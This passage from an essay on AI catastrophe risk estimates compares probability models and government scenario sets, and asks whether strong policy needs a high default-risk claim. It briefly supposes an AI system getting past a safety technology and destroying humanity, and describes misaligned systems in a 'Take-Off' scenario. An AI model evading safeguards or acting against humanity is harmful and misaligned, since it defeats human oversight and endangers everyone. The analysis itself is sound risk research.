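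Cappelen and colleagues work this out for several imaginary people. The last column of the table below shows the risk recalculated without the ban on research, with everything else unchanged.

| Imaginary person | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Doom | Doom if there is no ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% | 13% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% | 27% |
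| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% | 68% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% | 73% |

Apart from the optimist, the person with the most faith in a ban puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 48% overall and 68% without a ban. A newspaper could report either figure as that person's p(doom). The two figures are much closer for the pessimist, who doesn't expect a ban.

A ban has to accomplish a lot in this scheme, because Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. It might stop research beyond some level of capability or, in its most radical version, outlaw programming languages. They think a ban would be difficult to achieve because people would have to agree that AI threatens their existence, each country would have reasons to keep developing AI anyway, and no single player could stop the race. They also have no separate story for current policy. The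 safety work that companies already do counts towards alignment and oversight, while existing regulation might contribute to any of the last three stories.

They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. To get a figure below 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must still be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work in the remaining cases. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who considers the danger negligible, but it doesn't establish a high risk, because the inputs are judgments and small differences between them multiply. Raising each story's chance from 10% to 50% cuts the risk by a factor of more than ten.

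Safety work can also make the ban less likely by preventing a disaster that would give people a reason to impose it. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nobody is hurt, further research isn't banned, and ten years later a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

The policy example at the start shows how large this effect would need to be. Suppose better safety work reduced the risk under current policy from 15% to 14%, but the lack of accidents reduced the chance of strong policy from 20% to 10% and raised the chance of current policy by the same amount. The total risk would rise slightly, from 15.05% to 15.3%. Nobody knows whether the real effect is anywhere near that large. Cappelen and colleagues want people to be ready to use accidents to argue for a ban, though they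 don't recommend letting accidents happen. They may well get an opportunity, since the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050.

### Scenario sets for governments

Scenario writers can avoid the problem of averaging by describing several futures without giving them probabilities. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five such futures. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and security measures contain most of the harm. Progress is also slow in "Open Frontier", but widely available models cause more disruption. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI matches most people at most mental tasks, and the two scenarios differ mainly in how well workers and international cooperation fare. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at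 virtually everything, misaligned systems pose severe risks, and developers neglect safety in a race.

The first edition of these scenarios, which the office began in 2023, started from five important uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and experts voted to choose the five most varied and informative. Choosing for contrast is a sensible way to test plans, but it gives no reason to think the five scenarios are equally likely.

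The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, hopes that departments will use the 2026 set of scenarios as a "shared baseline". This is a looser use of the word than in climate policy, where a baseline is usually a single future. The Government Office for Science describes its scenarios as tools rather than predictions and does not assign them likelihoods. A new safety rule might look pointless in Slow Burn and far too weak in Take-Off, so a department that reported the result for only one scenario could make the rule look better or worse by choosing which one to report.

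The scenarios leave out "any policy intervention from the UK government" so that officials can use them to test their own ideas. This makes them a kind of no-policy baseline for the UK alone. Other governments can still act, and in Augmented Growth international standards keep most systems secure. It is unclear from the wording whether the scenarios exclude existing British policy or only new policy. The difference matters for estimating the value of a new British testing programme, because the UK AI Security Institute, which helped to produce the scenarios, already tests advanced models. It may matter less for extinction risk, because most of the leading developers are in other countries.

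None of the five is a current-policy baseline for the world. To build one, somebody would have to hold American, Chinese and European policy constant too, then vary the speed of progress.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) holds that there is "no business-as-usual scenario" for AI, and it doesn't offer one. CFG's *The future of AI* has five main scenarios with two endings each, ranging from a plateau, in which AI settles into useful but narrow applications, to an intelligence explosion. CFG's claim is about disruption, which could occur even if every government left its AI laws unchanged. One could therefore accept the claim and still construct a current-policy baseline that includes disruption.

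CFG started from nine statements that could each be true or false, for example that AI can speed up AI research threefold or that a reliable method of alignment exists. That gives 512 combinations, and the team discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to decisions. One of the nine statements is that at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, make a binding agreement to restrict the development of models above some threshold.

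A future without that agreement still includes other policies. In one ending of the plateau scenario, criminals use freely available models for a wave of cyberattacks, and the American, European and Chinese governments respond by banning the open publication of large models. Policy changes in response to events, as it would in real life. But this makes it hard to say how much any one policy achieved, because the futures also differ in technology and politics.

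CFG cites the SSPs, the storylines that climate researchers use, as one of its models. Climate modellers ran each SSP with and without climate policy, so they could compare futures that differed only in policy. CFG borrowed the combination of stories and numbers but did not vary policy within each story. A team could do so by writing the plateau and the intelligence explosion, for instance, three times each, with current policy, a rollback and a strong treaty. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but left them out so that readers would think about each future and the decisions that lead there.

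One scenario, "Plan A", does describe strong policy at length. The AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, published it in July 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a "wish list" rather than another prediction. Comparing "Plan A" with *AI 2027* would show what the plan achieves only if both scenarios shared the same assumptions about technology. Otherwise, the comparison would repeat the mistake of treating the difference between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 as the effect of climate policy.

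### Whether action needs the default claim

A supporter of strong policy might reply that none of this changes what governments should do, because strong policy is worth a great deal of money and inconvenience even if catastrophe is not the default. In the invented example, it reduces the risk from 15% to 4%. If the catastrophe is extinction, that would prevent roughly 900 million deaths on average among the 8.2 billion or so people now alive, without counting later generations. If the policy worked only a hundredth as well, it would still prevent about 9 million.

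The reply is right about most of the measures under discussion. Testing models before release, monitoring them in use and letting outsiders inspect a company's safety work would be worth doing if the risk of catastrophe were 15%, and probably if it were 2%. Kemp and colleagues argued similarly that unlikely climate catastrophes deserve study because so much would be lost.

Exaggerating the default risk matters more when the remedy is itself dangerous. Suppose a worldwide halt to AI development would cut the risk from AI to 4%, but enforcing it brought a separate 20% chance of an equally bad catastrophe, such as a world war. The combined risk would be about 23%, which is much lower than a default of 60% but higher than a default of 15%. These numbers are invented too, and a halt might be much safer than that or reduce the chance of war. But someone choosing between a halt and milder measures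 needs to know whether the risk without a halt is 60% or 15%.

A high default can also make existing safety work look worthless. In the example, current policy has already lowered the risk by 45 points, four times the further reduction that strong policy would bring. A government that believes the risk is still 60% may see little harm in relaxing its current rules, although losing all of them would be far worse than failing to strengthen them.

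If the catastrophe doesn't come, many people might react as Hanson feared and stop listening even to the researchers who had said the risk was 15%. Yet survival would be only weak evidence for a lower estimate. It is 40% likely if the risk is 60% and 85% likely if the risk is 15%, so it would favour the lower estimate by only about two to one.
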